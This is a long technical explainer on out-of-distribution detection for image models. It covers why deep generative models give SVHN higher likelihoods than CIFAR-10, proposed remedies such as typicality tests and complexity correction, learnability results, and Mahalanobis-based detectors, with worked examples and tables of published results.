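Neural networks that learn the distribution of CIFAR-10 images in detail can have an AUROC of about 0.08 when tested against SVHN, compared with 0.859 for the smoothness score. An AUROC of 0.08 means they nearly always rate SVHN images as more typical of the training data than CIFAR-10 images. When they are trained on SVHN and tested against CIFAR-10, they rank the two datasets correctly.

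### House numbers that seem likelier than photographs

A generative model learns to produce new examples that resemble its training data. Some generative models can also compute a probability density p(x), or likelihood, for any input. Training raises the density of the training images, and since the total probability must be 1, most other inputs must have a low density. This suggests an anomaly score that needs no class labels:

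```
s(x) = −log p(x)
```

Christopher Bishop proposed in 1994 that a classifier should reject inputs with a low density. *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2018) tested the idea with modern networks, mainly Glow, a flow-based model. A flow turns an image into a vector of the same length through a series of invertible steps, which lets it compute the image's density exactly.

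Likelihoods are reported in bits per dimension, which is −log₂ p(x) divided by the number of values in the image (3,072 for a 32 × 32 colour image). Fewer bits per dimension mean a higher likelihood.

| Glow's training data | New images from the same dataset | Images from another dataset |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 3.464 | 2.389 (SVHN) |
| Fashion-MNIST | 2.958 | 1.833 (MNIST) |

The gap of 1.075 bits per dimension between CIFAR-10 and SVHN adds up to about 3,300 bits per image, so a house number with an average score has a density about 2³³⁰⁰ times that of an average-scoring photograph. The whole range of SVHN scores had shifted, so a few odd images don't explain the gap. The result was the same for PixelCNN, which predicts an image one pixel at a time, and for a variational autoencoder (VAE), which compresses an image into a short code and reconstructs it.

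*WAIC, but Why?* (Choi, Jang and Alemi, 2018) independently reported the reversal, with an AUROC of 0.075 for Glow on SVHN. *Input Complexity and Out-of-Distribution Detection with Likelihood-Based Generative Models* (Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues, 2019) reported 0.083 for both Glow and a newer version of PixelCNN.

When Glow is trained on SVHN instead, it doesn't assign higher likelihoods to CIFAR-10 photographs. *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2019) tested both directions on batches of two images. The test flagged a batch if its average likelihood was unusually low or unusually high. With the model trained on SVHN, it flagged 98% of the CIFAR-10 batches and 1% of the SVHN batches. With the model trained on CIFAR-10, it flagged only 42% of the SVHN batches, even though unusually high likelihoods also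 counted as suspicious.

### The same reversal with exact densities

A reversal can occur without a neural network or an estimation error. Suppose the ID data are single numbers from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and the OOD data come from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 0.01. The detector knows the ID density exactly, so its score is:

```
s(x) = x²/2 + ½ · log(2π)
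```

The score rises with distance from zero. Most OOD numbers are closer to zero than most ID numbers, so they look more normal. If Z₁ and Z₂ are independent standard normal variables, the AUROC is:

```
P( 0.1 · |Z₁| > |Z₂| ) = (2/π) · arctan(0.1) ≈ 0.063
```

If the narrow distribution is ID instead, the score is 50x² plus a constant. It still rises with distance from zero, so the detector ranks all numbers in the same order as before. Because the ID and OOD labels have swapped, the AUROC is 1 − 0.063 = 0.937. A tester who ran only one pairing might conclude that density is a good anomaly score or that the detector is broken, depending on which pairing they ran.

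Additional dimensions push both values towards the extremes. The table gives the AUROC for inputs with several independent values, each distributed as above.

| Number of values | Broad distribution as ID | Narrow distribution as ID |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.063 | 0.937 |
| 2 | 0.010 | 0.990 |
| 4 | 0.0003 | 0.9997 |

With 3,072 independent values, an OOD variance only 10% lower than the ID variance gives AUROCs of about 0.002 and 0.998. A small difference in spread can therefore produce a near-zero score for one pairing and a near-perfect score for its reverse. These figures don't predict the result for real images, because neighbouring pixels in a photograph are far from independent.

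### The variance argument

Nalisnick and colleagues began their search for a cause with the two terms in a flow's density. If f is the flow and p_z is the simple distribution (here a standard Gaussian) that it maps images to, then:

```
log p(x) = log p_z(f(x)) + log |det ∂f/∂x|
```

The last term measures how much the flow stretches space around x. House numbers scored slightly lower than photographs on the p_z term, as expected, but much higher on the stretching term. To test whether stretching was the cause, Nalisnick and colleagues trained a version of Glow that stretches space equally everywhere. House numbers still had the higher likelihood. Averaging the likelihoods of five models didn't remove the gap, which was present throughout training.

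Their explanation approximates log p(x) near the mean of the data by a quadratic function. Let p* be the training distribution and q the OOD distribution, with the same mean and with covariance matrices Σ_p* and Σ_q. If H is the matrix of second derivatives of log p at the mean, the difference in average log-likelihood is:

```
E_q[log p(x)] − E_p*[log p(x)] ≈ ½ · Tr( H · (Σ_q − Σ_p*) )
```

In the one-dimensional example, H is −1 and the variances are 0.01 and 1, so the difference is ½ × (−1) × (−0.99) = 0.495 in favour of the OOD data. The approximation is exact in this case because the logarithm of a normal density is quadratic.

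For the version of Glow with equal stretching, the formula depends only on the variance of each pixel. Summed over all pixel positions, the variances in the three colour channels are 49.6, 52.7 and 53.6 for SVHN, and 61.9, 59.2 and 68.1 for CIFAR-10. The variance is lower for SVHN in every channel, so the formula gives SVHN the higher likelihood whatever weights the network learns. This would also explain why averaging five models made no difference.

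Nalisnick and colleagues tested two further predictions. Moving every pixel towards middle grey, which reduces the variance, raised the likelihood of both CIFAR-10 and SVHN images, as predicted. A model trained on ImageNet, which has the highest variance of the natural-image sets they compared, gave higher likelihoods to CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and especially SVHN than to ImageNet. But the quadratic approximation is reliable only near the mean, and the version that holds for any weights applies only to models with equal stretching. The approximation also predicts only average likelihoods, which don't determine an AUROC.

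### Input complexity

Serrà and colleagues proposed that the likelihood mostly reflects how complex an image is. They measured complexity by compressing the image without loss and dividing the file size in bits by the number of values, giving L(x). For models trained on CIFAR-10, the correlation between likelihood and compressed size was −0.90 or stronger with each of three compressors: PNG, JPEG2000 and FLIF. Their remedy subtracts complexity from the anomaly score, with both in bits per dimension:

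```
S(x) = −log₂ p(x) / d − L(x)
```

Here d is the number of values in the image. In an invented example, a photograph takes 3.5 bits per dimension under the model and 4.5 with the compressor, while a house number takes 2.4 and 2.9. The house number looks more normal by likelihood alone. But S is −1.0 for the photograph and −0.5 for the house number, so the house number gets the higher anomaly score. The model trained on photographs saves fewer bits over the general-purpose compressor on the house number than on the photograph.

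The table gives AUROC for Glow trained on CIFAR-10. The two-sided score measures how far an image's likelihood is above or below the average.

| OOD set | Likelihood | Compressed size alone | Two-sided likelihood | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-colour images | 0.024 | 0.000 | 0.963 | 1.000 |
| SVHN | 0.083 | 0.077 | 0.845 | 0.950 |
| Traffic signs | 0.609 | 0.356 | 0.689 | 0.931 |
| CelebA (faces) | 0.621 | 0.414 | 0.458 | 0.863 |
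| CIFAR-100 | 0.582 | 0.483 | 0.576 | 0.736 |
| Random noise | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

On SVHN, compressed size alone gives practically the same AUROC as the likelihood, which fits the proposal. On traffic signs and faces, however, the likelihood scores above chance and compressed size scores below it, so the two aren't interchangeable.

Serrà and colleagues also tested complexity directly by averaging random noise over larger and larger blocks. They found that the likelihood rose as the images became simpler. But averaging independent pixels also reduces their variance, so this experiment can't separate the effects of complexity and variance.

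The single-colour and noise images in the table are more informative because both sets have the same mean and variance at each pixel. Serrà and colleagues drew the colour values for both from the same uniform distribution, once per image for the single colours and separately for every pixel for the noise. On a scale from 0 to 1, the variance is 1/12, or about 85 per channel when summed over the image, which is higher than CIFAR-10's. A rule based only on pixel variances would give both sets a lower likelihood than CIFAR-10. Noise did have a lower likelihood, but the single colours had a much higher one. The relationship between neighbouring pixels must therefore matter too, and compressed size reflects this. The result is evidence against the simplified variance rule, but not against the general formula, whose covariance matrices include those relationships.

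The choice of compressor can decide how well S works, although Serrà and colleagues call it parameter-free. With Glow trained on Fashion-MNIST and tested on MNIST, S had an AUROC of 0.997 with FLIF, 0.841 with PNG and 0.493 with JPEG2000. On CIFAR-10 against SVHN, JPEG2000 was the best of the three and PNG the worst. Model size also matters. The smallest Glow they tested reached an AUROC of only 0.765 on SVHN.

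These tests used the models' training images as the ID images. With Glow, S had an AUROC of 0.618 on new CIFAR-10 images, although they should have been indistinguishable from the training images. The AUROC of 0.736 for CIFAR-100 is therefore only 0.118 higher than the result for images that aren't OOD.

### Typical sets

A model can assign high density to a point and still rarely produce inputs near it. For example, a vector of 3,072 independent standard normal values, one for each value in a CIFAR-10 image, has an average squared length of 3,072, so its length is usually close to √3072 ≈ 55.4. More than 99.9% of samples have a length between 53 and 58. The density is highest at the origin, where it is e¹⁵³⁶ (about 10⁶⁶⁷) times as high as at a distance of 55.4. Samples practically never land near the origin because the region around it has far less volume than the shell at a distance of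 about 55.4.

If the origin stands for a plain grey picture, the samples look like coloured noise around that grey. The anomaly score −log p(x) is lowest for the plain picture, even though the model would practically never generate it. Nalisnick and colleagues suggested in 2019 that house numbers have a similar position relative to CIFAR-10, since models trained on CIFAR-10 never generate anything resembling a house number.

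Their test checks whether inputs belong to the typical set, which contains inputs whose −log p(x) is close to its average value, the entropy H. For a batch of M images, the test statistic is:

```
ε = | (1/M) · Σ_m −log p(x_m) − H |
```

They estimated H from the training images and set the threshold so that about 99% of held-out ID batches would pass. The table shows how many OOD batches the test flagged with Glow.

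| Training data | OOD data | 2 images | 10 images | 25 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 98% | 100% | 100% |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 42% | 100% | 100% |
| ImageNet | SVHN | 78% | 100% | 100% |
| ImageNet | CIFAR-10 | 2% | 20% | 74% |

Averaging over a batch makes even a small difference in likelihood detectable if all the images come from the same source, but a detector in use may see one house number among many photographs. A standard t-test on the likelihoods did about as well as the typicality test in these experiments, so the results don't depend on the idea of a typical set. For single images, the two-sided scores from Serrà and colleagues are a better guide. They reached 0.845 on SVHN, slightly below the smoothness score, but 0.458 on faces.

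*Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models* (2020) generalises the typicality test and reports that it works well on the pairings where likelihood had failed. The paper concludes that those failures aren't clear evidence of a badly calibrated model. The one-sided score can fail even with a perfect model, as the normal distributions show, but the success of another test doesn't establish that the model was accurate.

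A conceptual objection, made in a post on TransferLab (a machine-learning site run by appliedAI), is that a small region around the origin is still more probable than any region of the same size in the shell. The origin is unusual only if one compares vectors by their length. Whether a plain grey image counts as an anomaly therefore depends on which inputs one chooses to treat as similar.

### Whether the estimated densities are wrong

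Few CIFAR-10 photographs look like house numbers, so the true density of CIFAR-10 may be very low around house numbers. If so, the models have misestimated the density. The example with normal distributions doesn't rule this out, because the ID distribution there often produces all of the OOD values, whereas house numbers may be far from any CIFAR-10 photograph.

Choi and colleagues found signs that Glow fits even its own training data imperfectly. Its latent vectors should have lengths close to 55.4, but the average lengths for CIFAR-10, SVHN and faces ranged from 42 to 54. An anomaly score based on how far a vector's length is from 55.4 had an AUROC of 0.744 on SVHN and 0.229 on faces. Typicality alone therefore explains this model's behavior poorly.

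If the training data don't determine the density of house numbers, models trained separately might disagree about it. Choi and colleagues trained five and used the following score, which they call WAIC after a criterion in statistics. A lower value means a more unusual input:

```
WAIC(x) = average of log p(x) over the models − variance of log p(x) over the models
```

"WAIC, but Why?" reported an AUROC of 1.000 on SVHN and 0.997 on faces. It also showed on a simple Gaussian that WAIC, like the likelihood, is highest at the centre, so it can't work by recognising the typical set. WAIC succeeded on SVHN because the likelihoods varied more between the models there.

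However, Nalisnick and colleagues could not reproduce this result in 2019. They also used five Glow models, but the WAIC values of SVHN overlapped with or exceeded those of CIFAR-10. Neither the optimiser nor the early-stopping rule that Choi and colleagues had used made a difference. Even if the result had replicated, WAIC would detect only errors that vary between models, so it would miss the error if all five overestimated the density of smooth images in the same way.

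Comparing different types of model gives stronger evidence that models can misestimate the density. Nalisnick and colleagues trained Glow, a VAE and PixelCNN on Fashion-MNIST and tested them on batches of 25 images from NotMNIST, a collection of letters in different typefaces. The typicality test flagged every batch with Glow and the VAE, but only 1% with PixelCNN. If all three models had estimated the density accurately, their results would have matched, so at least one must be inaccurate. Variance, complexity or the true typical set cannot account for the difference, because they are properties of the data, which was the same for all three models.

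When Nalisnick and colleagues estimated H from Glow samples instead of training images, the test no longer flagged any NotMNIST batches, even with 25 images per batch. The samples' likelihoods were more spread out than those of real images, which is another sign that the model hadn't learned the right distribution.

These results show that misestimation occurs, but they don't show that it causes the SVHN reversal, which occurs in all three types of model. The explanations also aren't mutually exclusive. For example, a model might misestimate densities in a way that favours simple images, and many simple images also have low variance.

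### The same inputs in different coordinates

Better density estimates wouldn't solve the problem in general. In *Perfect density models cannot guarantee anomaly detection* (2020), Le Lan and Dinh argue that the ranking depends on how the inputs are expressed, even if the density is exactly right. Suppose an invertible function f turns x into y = f(x), so that no information is lost. In one dimension, the new density is:

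```
p_Y(f(x)) = p_X(x) / |f′(x)|
```

Where f stretches the number line, the same probability covers a longer interval, so the density falls. Let f be the cumulative distribution function of x, which gives the share of the distribution below x. Its derivative is the density, so the transformed density is p_X(x) / p_X(x) = 1 for every ID value. Inputs with several values can also be mapped to a uniform distribution by transforming each value in turn according to its distribution given the earlier ones.

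The one-dimensional example shows how this affects a benchmark score. The ID data again have variance 1 and the OOD data variance 0.01, and Φ is the ID cumulative distribution function. The last row adds another invertible function, which spreads out the middle of the range and compresses the ends.

| How the number is expressed | Where the ID density is highest | AUROC of the exact density score |
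|---|---|---|
| x | In the middle | 0.063 |
| Φ(x) | The same everywhere | 0.500 |
| sin²( π · Φ(x) / 2 ) | At both ends | 0.937 |

All three rows contain the same ID and OOD inputs, and each version can be converted into the others, yet the result goes from almost always wrong to chance to almost always right. An image file is likewise one of many possible encodings of a scene, and there is no general reason for low density in its pixel values to coincide with unfamiliar content. Even a perfect density model therefore doesn't guarantee correct detection, though density in pixel values may still work on a given pairing.

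Le Lan and Dinh proposed the principle that, with unlimited data and model capacity, a detector's result shouldn't change under any continuous, invertible re-expression of the inputs. According to TransferLab, reviewers for the machine-learning conference ICLR rejected their paper mainly because they disagreed with this principle. The paper later appeared in the journal *Entropy*.

TransferLab agrees with the reviewers and illustrates the objection with a hypothetical experiment. The states of some particles are spread evenly between 0 and 1, except in one short interval where they are half as common. Scientists want to find that interval, but they can only tell which of two particles has the higher state. For each particle, they record the share of other particles with a lower state. That share is the cumulative distribution function at the particle's state, so the records are uniform wherever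 the interval is, and the scientists can't find it no matter how much data they collect.

A simple histogram of the original states would show the interval. But a detector that satisfied the principle would have to give the same answer for the states as for the shares, so it would fail on both. In one dimension, such a detector could only flag certain percentiles fixed in advance. The example in the table still holds, but the objection implies that a useful detector has to rely on a particular way of expressing the inputs, which the user has to justify.

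One way to make the choice explicit is to compare the density with that of a reference distribution r:

```
s(x) = log r(x) − log p(x)
```

Re-expressing the data changes both densities by the same factor, which cancels in their ratio. S is such a ratio if the compressor is treated as the reference model. But the choice of reference determines what counts as anomalous. In the example with variances 1 and 0.01, a reference with variance 0.01 gives an AUROC of 0.937, while one with variance 100 gives 0.063, no better than the density alone. The better reference is the OOD distribution itself, which a user generally doesn't know.

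### Remedies on ninety-two pairings

Many of these remedies became known for fixing the failure on CIFAR-10 against SVHN and a few similar pairings. In *DOI*, Chen, Xie and colleagues (2021) ran a much wider comparison with 92 pairings of 14 image datasets, usually testing both directions. They included a pairing only if an ordinary classifier trained on images from both datasets could separate them with an AUROC of at least 0.999, so none of the pairings is hard for a network that has seen examples of each.

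The plain likelihood failed on 28 of the 92. With a VAE trained on faces, for instance, it scored 0.98 on scenes from LSUN and 0.02 on SVHN. The table compares other papers' results for the well-known pairing with Chen and colleagues' averages. Their flow is RealNVP, a predecessor of Glow.

| Anomaly score | CIFAR-10 against SVHN | Average, VAE | Average, PixelCNN | Average, flow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
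| Likelihood | 0.083 | 0.701 | 0.723 | 0.692 |
| WAIC | 1.000 | 0.746 | 0.822 | 0.837 |
| Ratio to a background model | 0.912 | 0.695 | 0.775 | 0.640 |
| Two-sided likelihood | 0.845 | 0.897 | 0.843 | 0.897 |

The background model is a second generative model, trained on altered ID images and meant to capture what an image shares with any other image, such as a plain background. The ratio raised the average with PixelCNN, the type of model it was designed for, but lowered it with the VAE and the flow. The two-sided score had the best average of the three remedies with every model, although it was the weakest of them on the famous pairing. Chen and colleagues' version of this score uses an image's rank among the training likelihoods and differs slightly from the one Serrà and colleagues tested.

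Detectors that use a classifier instead of a generative model also did worse on the wider collection. ODIN averaged 0.607, compared with a reported 0.966 on CIFAR-10 against SVHN, and the Mahalanobis detector averaged 0.830, compared with a reported 0.991. When Chen and colleagues used Omniglot, a set of handwritten characters, as ID data, they found that S could do worse than the likelihood alone, because its correction, designed to reverse a wrong ranking, can damage one that was already right.

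Several of the 14 datasets contain small grey characters or synthetic images, which affects the averages. Chen and colleagues also ran the competing methods themselves while proposing their own. But the 28 failures of the likelihood are enough to show that the SVHN result wasn't isolated.

A model that succeeds on the famous pairing can fail on the same datasets when the brightness of the images changes. *Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection on Deep Probabilistic Generative Models* (2021) reports results for several background models on SVHN images at different brightness levels. One model's AUROC was 0.947 at normal brightness, 0.995 at a fifth of normal and 0.312 at 1.8 times normal. *Multiscale Score Matching for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2020) describes a detector that uses the gradient of the log-density at several noise levels instead of the density. The detector outperformed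 earlier generative detectors on CIFAR-10 against SVHN, but that result alone doesn't show how it would do on the other 91 pairings.

Chen and colleagues also tested a reference model trained on the OOD dataset itself. The ratio between the two densities had an average AUROC of at least 0.99 with every type of model. This fits the 2018 measurements by Nalisnick and colleagues, in which SVHN images took 2.389 bits per dimension under a model trained on CIFAR-10 but 2.057 under one trained on SVHN. The densities contain the information needed to separate the datasets, but extracting it this way requires training examples of the OOD data.

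Chen and colleagues' own method replaces those examples with the test image. It trains a copy of the ID model for 64 steps on shifted and rotated versions of that image, then measures how much the image's likelihood has improved. The likelihood should improve more for an unfamiliar image, because the model had not already learned to describe similar ones. The average AUROC was between 0.943 and 0.976, and the method took about seven seconds per image. Chen and colleagues developed it on the same collection of pairings, so these averages may somewhat overstate its performance on new ones.

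## What a classifier's features can and cannot reveal

Most detectors for image classifiers use the features or logits of a network trained to tell known classes apart, rather than estimating the density of pixel values. Nothing in that training encourages the features to preserve properties that don't help separate the classes. If the features have lost what makes an input unusual, no detector that relies on them can recover it.

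### A network that keeps only colour

Suppose a network sorts red squares from blue squares. Colour is enough to tell them apart, so the network keeps two features, the amount of red and the amount of blue, and no information about shape.

| Input | Status | Features |
|---|---|---|
| Red square | ID | (1, 0) |
| Blue square | ID | (0, 1) |
| Green square | OOD | (0, 0) |
| Red circle | OOD | (1, 0) |

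A detector that measures the distance to the nearest training example gives the green square a score of 1 and every familiar square a score of 0, so its AUROC on green squares is 1. The red circle has the same features as a red square, so any detector that uses only these features must give both the same score. If the OOD set contains equal numbers of red and blue circles, and the ID set equal numbers of red and blue squares, the AUROC is 0.5 for any such detector, however many squares it was trained on. A detector could get a higher AUROC on red circles alone by giving everything red a high score, but it would flag red squares just as often.

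Something similar happens with photographs. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, trained a ResNet-18 on three CIFAR-10 classes: airplanes, cats and trucks. It was 95% accurate on these classes, but its features for dogs overlapped almost entirely with its features for cats, and the Mahalanobis detector had an AUROC of 0.537 on dogs. Distinguishing cats from trucks doesn't require the features that distinguish cats from dogs. A smaller network trained on automobiles and trucks classified dogs as trucks, with about the same confidence as for real trucks.

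### The best score depends on the OOD inputs

Even if the features preserve the relevant difference between ID and OOD inputs, no single score is best at detecting every kind of OOD input. Suppose each input has one feature x, and ID values follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, written N(0, 1). The table gives the AUROC of three scores against four OOD distributions.

| Score | N(3, 1) | N(−3, 1) | Equal mixture of the two | N(0, 0.01) |
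|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | 0.983 | 0.017 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| −x | 0.017 | 0.983 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| \|x\| | 0.967 | 0.967 | 0.967 | 0.063 |

The score |x| detects OOD inputs on both sides of the ID data, though it is slightly worse than x at detecting those from N(3, 1). When thresholds are set to accept 95% of ID inputs, |x| accepts 15% of inputs from N(3, 1), compared with 9% for x. But |x| fails on the narrow distribution, as exact density scores did.

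If p is the ID density and q the OOD density, the best possible score is the likelihood ratio q(x)/p(x), or any score that ranks inputs in the same order. By a standard result in statistics, the Neyman–Pearson lemma, no other score catches more OOD inputs at the same rate of false alarms. For the first three columns of the table, the logarithm of the ratio is:

```
OOD data from N(3, 1):     log q(x)/p(x) =  3x − 4.5
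OOD data from N(−3, 1):    log q(x)/p(x) = −3x − 4.5
Equal mixture:             log q(x)/p(x) = log cosh(3x) − 4.5
```

The first ratio rises with x, the second falls with x, and the third rises with |x|. Each score is therefore best for a particular q. A user who picks a score without knowing q is assuming something about the OOD inputs, even if the score's formula uses only ID data.

A more accurate description of the ID data doesn't remove this dependence. Li and colleagues take N(0, 1) as the ID distribution and N(2, 1) as the OOD distribution, and score inputs by their density under a model N(μ, 1). The correct model, with μ = 0, has an AUROC of 0.855. Decreasing μ makes the model fit the ID data worse but raises the AUROC towards 0.921, because the score then ranks inputs by x. If the OOD data came from N(−2, 1) instead, the same change would lower the AUROC towards 0.079.

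### Learning a detector from ID data alone

Fang and five co-authors (2022), in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, asked when any algorithm could learn a good detector without OOD examples. The longer *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024) gives results both for AUROC and for risk, the average loss from a detector's decisions. The algorithm sees n labelled ID examples and then faces an OOD distribution from a given set of possibilities. Detection is learnable under AUROC if, for every permitted pair of ID and OOD distributions:

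```
best AUROC of any available score − expected AUROC of the learned score ≤ ε(n)
```

Here ε(n) must shrink to zero as n grows and must be the same function for every pair. "Available" scores are those that a chosen type of model can represent.

The normal distributions show why this is demanding. Suppose the OOD data come from either N(3, 1) or N(−3, 1), and the available scores include x, −x and |x|. The best possible AUROC is 0.983 in both cases, achieved by x in the first and −x in the second. The training data come from N(0, 1) either way, so they can't help the algorithm choose between x and −x. Since |x| is the best score for the equal mixture, no score can average more than 0.967 over the two cases. Every score is therefore at least 0.016 below the best AUROC in one of the cases, however large n is, so detection isn't learnable here.

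The results of Fang and colleagues depend on which distributions may occur:

| Assumption | Result |
|---|---|
| ID and OOD distributions may overlap without restriction | Not learnable |
| ID and OOD distributions never overlap | Still not learnable under some conditions; for detectors based on fully connected networks, learnable only if the set of possible inputs is finite |
| There are finitely many possible ID distributions | Learnable under risk exactly when a "compatibility" condition holds |
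| OOD images clearly differ from ID images in both label and style | Learnable |

The guarantee for finite input sets is less reassuring than it seems. There are about 10⁷³⁹⁸ possible colour images of 32 × 32 pixels with 256 levels per channel, which is a finite number. But one way to meet the guarantee is to memorise every in-distribution input and flag everything else, and no training set could be large enough for that.

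Fang and colleagues conclude that nobody should expect one detection algorithm to work universally. Their negative results still allow for useful detectors, because the definition compares a detector with the best score for each OOD distribution. In the example above, |x| never meets the definition, yet its AUROC is 0.967 in both cases. A detector that falls 0.5 short would also fail to meet the definition, so "unlearnable" alone doesn't show how serious the problem is.

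Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, weaken the requirement that one guarantee hold uniformly over all distributions. Several of the negative results become positive under this non-uniform version, but the shortfall of 0.016 would remain because it doesn't shrink with more ID data.

### Why Mahalanobis distance misses near-OOD inputs

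Fang and colleagues' positive result for clearly different images fits a familiar pattern: the Mahalanobis detector often does well on far-OOD inputs and poorly on near-OOD ones. Ren, Fort and colleagues (2021), in *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection*, explain this by splitting the distance into independent directions. For a feature vector z and class k:

```
MD_k(z) = l_1²/λ_1 + l_2²/λ_2 + … + l_D²/λ_D
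```

Here l_d is the deviation from the class mean along direction d, and λ_d is the variance of that deviation within a class. If the features are Gaussian, each term averages 1 for ID inputs, so the total averages D, the number of directions, with a standard deviation of √(2D). For 1,024 directions, the mean is 1,024 and the standard deviation is about 45.

Suppose an OOD input is shifted by 8 standard deviations in one direction. This adds 64 to its expected distance, which is a large change in that direction but little more than the ordinary variation of the total. A shift of only half a standard deviation in almost all directions adds about 256. Far-OOD inputs tend to differ in many directions, while near-OOD inputs may differ in only a few.

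Ren and colleagues simulated the first case with two classes whose means differed only in the first of 1,024 dimensions, at −1 and 1, with a standard deviation of 0.25 in every dimension. The OOD points had means of −3 and 3 in the first dimension and matched the ID points in the other 1,023. The first dimension alone was enough to separate ID and OOD points perfectly, but the Mahalanobis detector had an AUROC of only 0.83.

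Their remedy, the relative Mahalanobis distance, fits one more Gaussian to all the training features together, ignoring the class labels. It has mean μ_0 and covariance Σ_0, and the distance to it is MD_0. For Gaussians, the log-density is minus half the distance plus a constant, so subtracting the two distances gives a likelihood ratio:

```
log p_k(z) = −½ · MD_k(z) + constant
log p_0(z) = −½ · MD_0(z) + constant

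s(x) = min_k MD_k(z) − MD_0(z)
     = −2 · max_k [ log p_k(z) − log p_0(z) ] + constant
```

In a direction where all classes have the same mean, the two Gaussians match, so their terms cancel. Where the class means are far apart, the overall variance is much larger than the variance within a class, so the subtracted term is small and most of the class distance remains. In the simulation, ID points then average about 0 and OOD points about 56, and the AUROC rises to 1.

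The correction therefore assumes that unfamiliar classes differ from familiar ones along the same directions that separate the familiar classes from each other. The table shows how the simulation's results change when this assumption fails. The simulation assumes that the detector knows both Gaussians exactly.

| How OOD points differ from ID points | Mahalanobis | Relative Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|
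| 8 standard deviations in the direction that separates the classes | 0.83 | 1.00 |
| 8 standard deviations in one other direction | 0.83 | 0.50 |
| Half a standard deviation in all 1,023 other directions | 0.9998 | 0.50 |

In the last two rows, the correction removes the only evidence that the points are unusual, even though the features contain it.

Ren and colleagues found the pattern their explanation predicts in real data. With CIFAR-100 as ID and CIFAR-10 as OOD, the two datasets differed clearly along the 120 directions with the largest variance and hardly at all along the rest. They report results for networks trained from scratch and for a vision transformer before and after fine-tuning on the ID data.

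| Network and ID/OOD pair | Mahalanobis | Relative Mahalanobis | Softmax baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| From scratch, CIFAR-100 / CIFAR-10 | 0.749 | 0.810 | 0.801 |
| From scratch, CIFAR-10 / CIFAR-100 | 0.885 | 0.897 | 0.893 |
| From scratch, DNA of known / unknown bacteria | 0.531 | 0.690 | 0.665 |
| Transformer before fine-tuning, CIFAR-100 / CIFAR-10 | 0.672 | 0.799 | not available |
| Transformer after fine-tuning, CIFAR-100 / CIFAR-10 | 0.944 | 0.931 | 0.923 |

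The relative version clearly improves on the plain distance in three rows, but for the networks trained from scratch, it is barely better than the softmax baseline on the image pairs. After fine-tuning, it is slightly worse than the plain distance. Ren and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning removes many of the uninformative directions, which leaves less to correct.

On the bacterial DNA, the plain Mahalanobis distance became worse at detecting out-of-distribution inputs as the classifier improved. Between 50,000 and 500,000 training steps, the network's test accuracy rose from 82.2% to 85.7%, but the distance's AUROC fell from 0.662 to 0.531. The AUROC of the relative Mahalanobis distance rose with accuracy and then levelled off.

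Other changes to the covariance can help. *Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection via Dynamic Covariance Calibration* (2025) reports that its adjustment raised the plain Mahalanobis detector's average AUROC from 0.688 to 0.798 in near-OOD tests with a ResNet-18. The adjustment also improved the relative Mahalanobis detector.

### What normalising the features adds

Relative Mahalanobis distance still treats the features as Gaussian, with one covariance for all classes. *Mahalanobis++* (Müller and Hein, 2025) found that the features of many ImageNet networks violate both assumptions. If a class's features were Gaussian in a thousand dimensions, their lengths would all be similar. In a SwinV2 transformer, the lengths varied much more, both within and between classes.

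The length of a feature vector also influenced the anomaly score, with long vectors scoring high and short ones scoring low whether or not the image was ID. This can happen, for example, when the class means are close to zero in most directions, because doubling a vector's length then roughly quadruples its distance terms in those directions. Many OOD images had short feature vectors, so the detector accepted them.

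Mahalanobis++ scales each feature vector to length one, as the nearest-neighbour detector does, before estimating the means and the covariance. It scales each test input's features the same way.

Müller and Hein also measured how far the variance within each class deviated from the shared variance, with 0 meaning perfect agreement. The table gives this deviation for three networks, along with their average FPR95 over five OOD sets. The last network was trained with augreg, a selected combination of augmentation and regularisation.

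| Network | Deviation before | Deviation after | FPR95, Mahalanobis | FPR95, Mahalanobis++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SwinV2-B | 0.26 | 0.12 | 41.6% | 26.7% |
| DeiT3-B | 0.24 | 0.15 | 39.8% | 32.5% |
| ViT-B, augreg | 0.05 | 0.05 | 25.7% | 28.3% |

Normalising helped the two networks that violated the assumptions most and slightly hurt the one that already satisfied them. Over 44 networks, it lowered the average FPR95 from 42.5% to 34.9% and helped all but three. One ResNet-50, trained with a contrastive method, improved from 95.5%, about what random scores would give, to 44.5%. That network accounts for only 1.2 points of the 7.6-point average reduction, so most of the gain came from the other networks.

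The improvement was larger on near-OOD images, averaging 10.9 points on NINCO. Normalising also helped the relative version, but less, from 41.8% to 38.9% over the five sets. Once the features had equal length, the plain distance usually did better than the relative version.

A detector that does well on difficult photographs can still fail on simple artificial images, and the change fixed this too. NINCO includes 17 artificial unit tests, such as black or single-colour images, which produce weak activations and therefore short feature vectors. Müller and Hein counted a test as failed if the detector accepted at least 10% of its images. The plain Mahalanobis detector failed 5 tests with a ConvNeXtV2 network, 10 with SwinV2 and 14 with a transformer pretrained with CLIP. Mahalanobis++ passed every test with all three networks.

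A closer fit to the ID features doesn't always improve detection, however. Li and colleagues took the Gaussian model behind the Mahalanobis detector, fitted to ResNet-50 features of ImageNet, and gradually replaced its covariance with one that gives every direction the same variance. The fit grew steadily worse, but the detector's AUROC on ImageNet-OOD, a set of images from classes outside ImageNet-1k, rose at every step. Mahalanobis++ may therefore help less by improving the Gaussian fit than by removing the features' length, which was misleading on these OOD sets.

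### Whether detectors measure the wrong thing

Li and colleagues argue that such repairs can't solve the underlying problem. A feature-based detector measures how far an input's features lie from those of the training data. A confidence-based detector measures how uncertain the classifier is about which known label applies. Neither quantity is the probability that the input came from another distribution, so each detector makes errors where its score doesn't match that probability.

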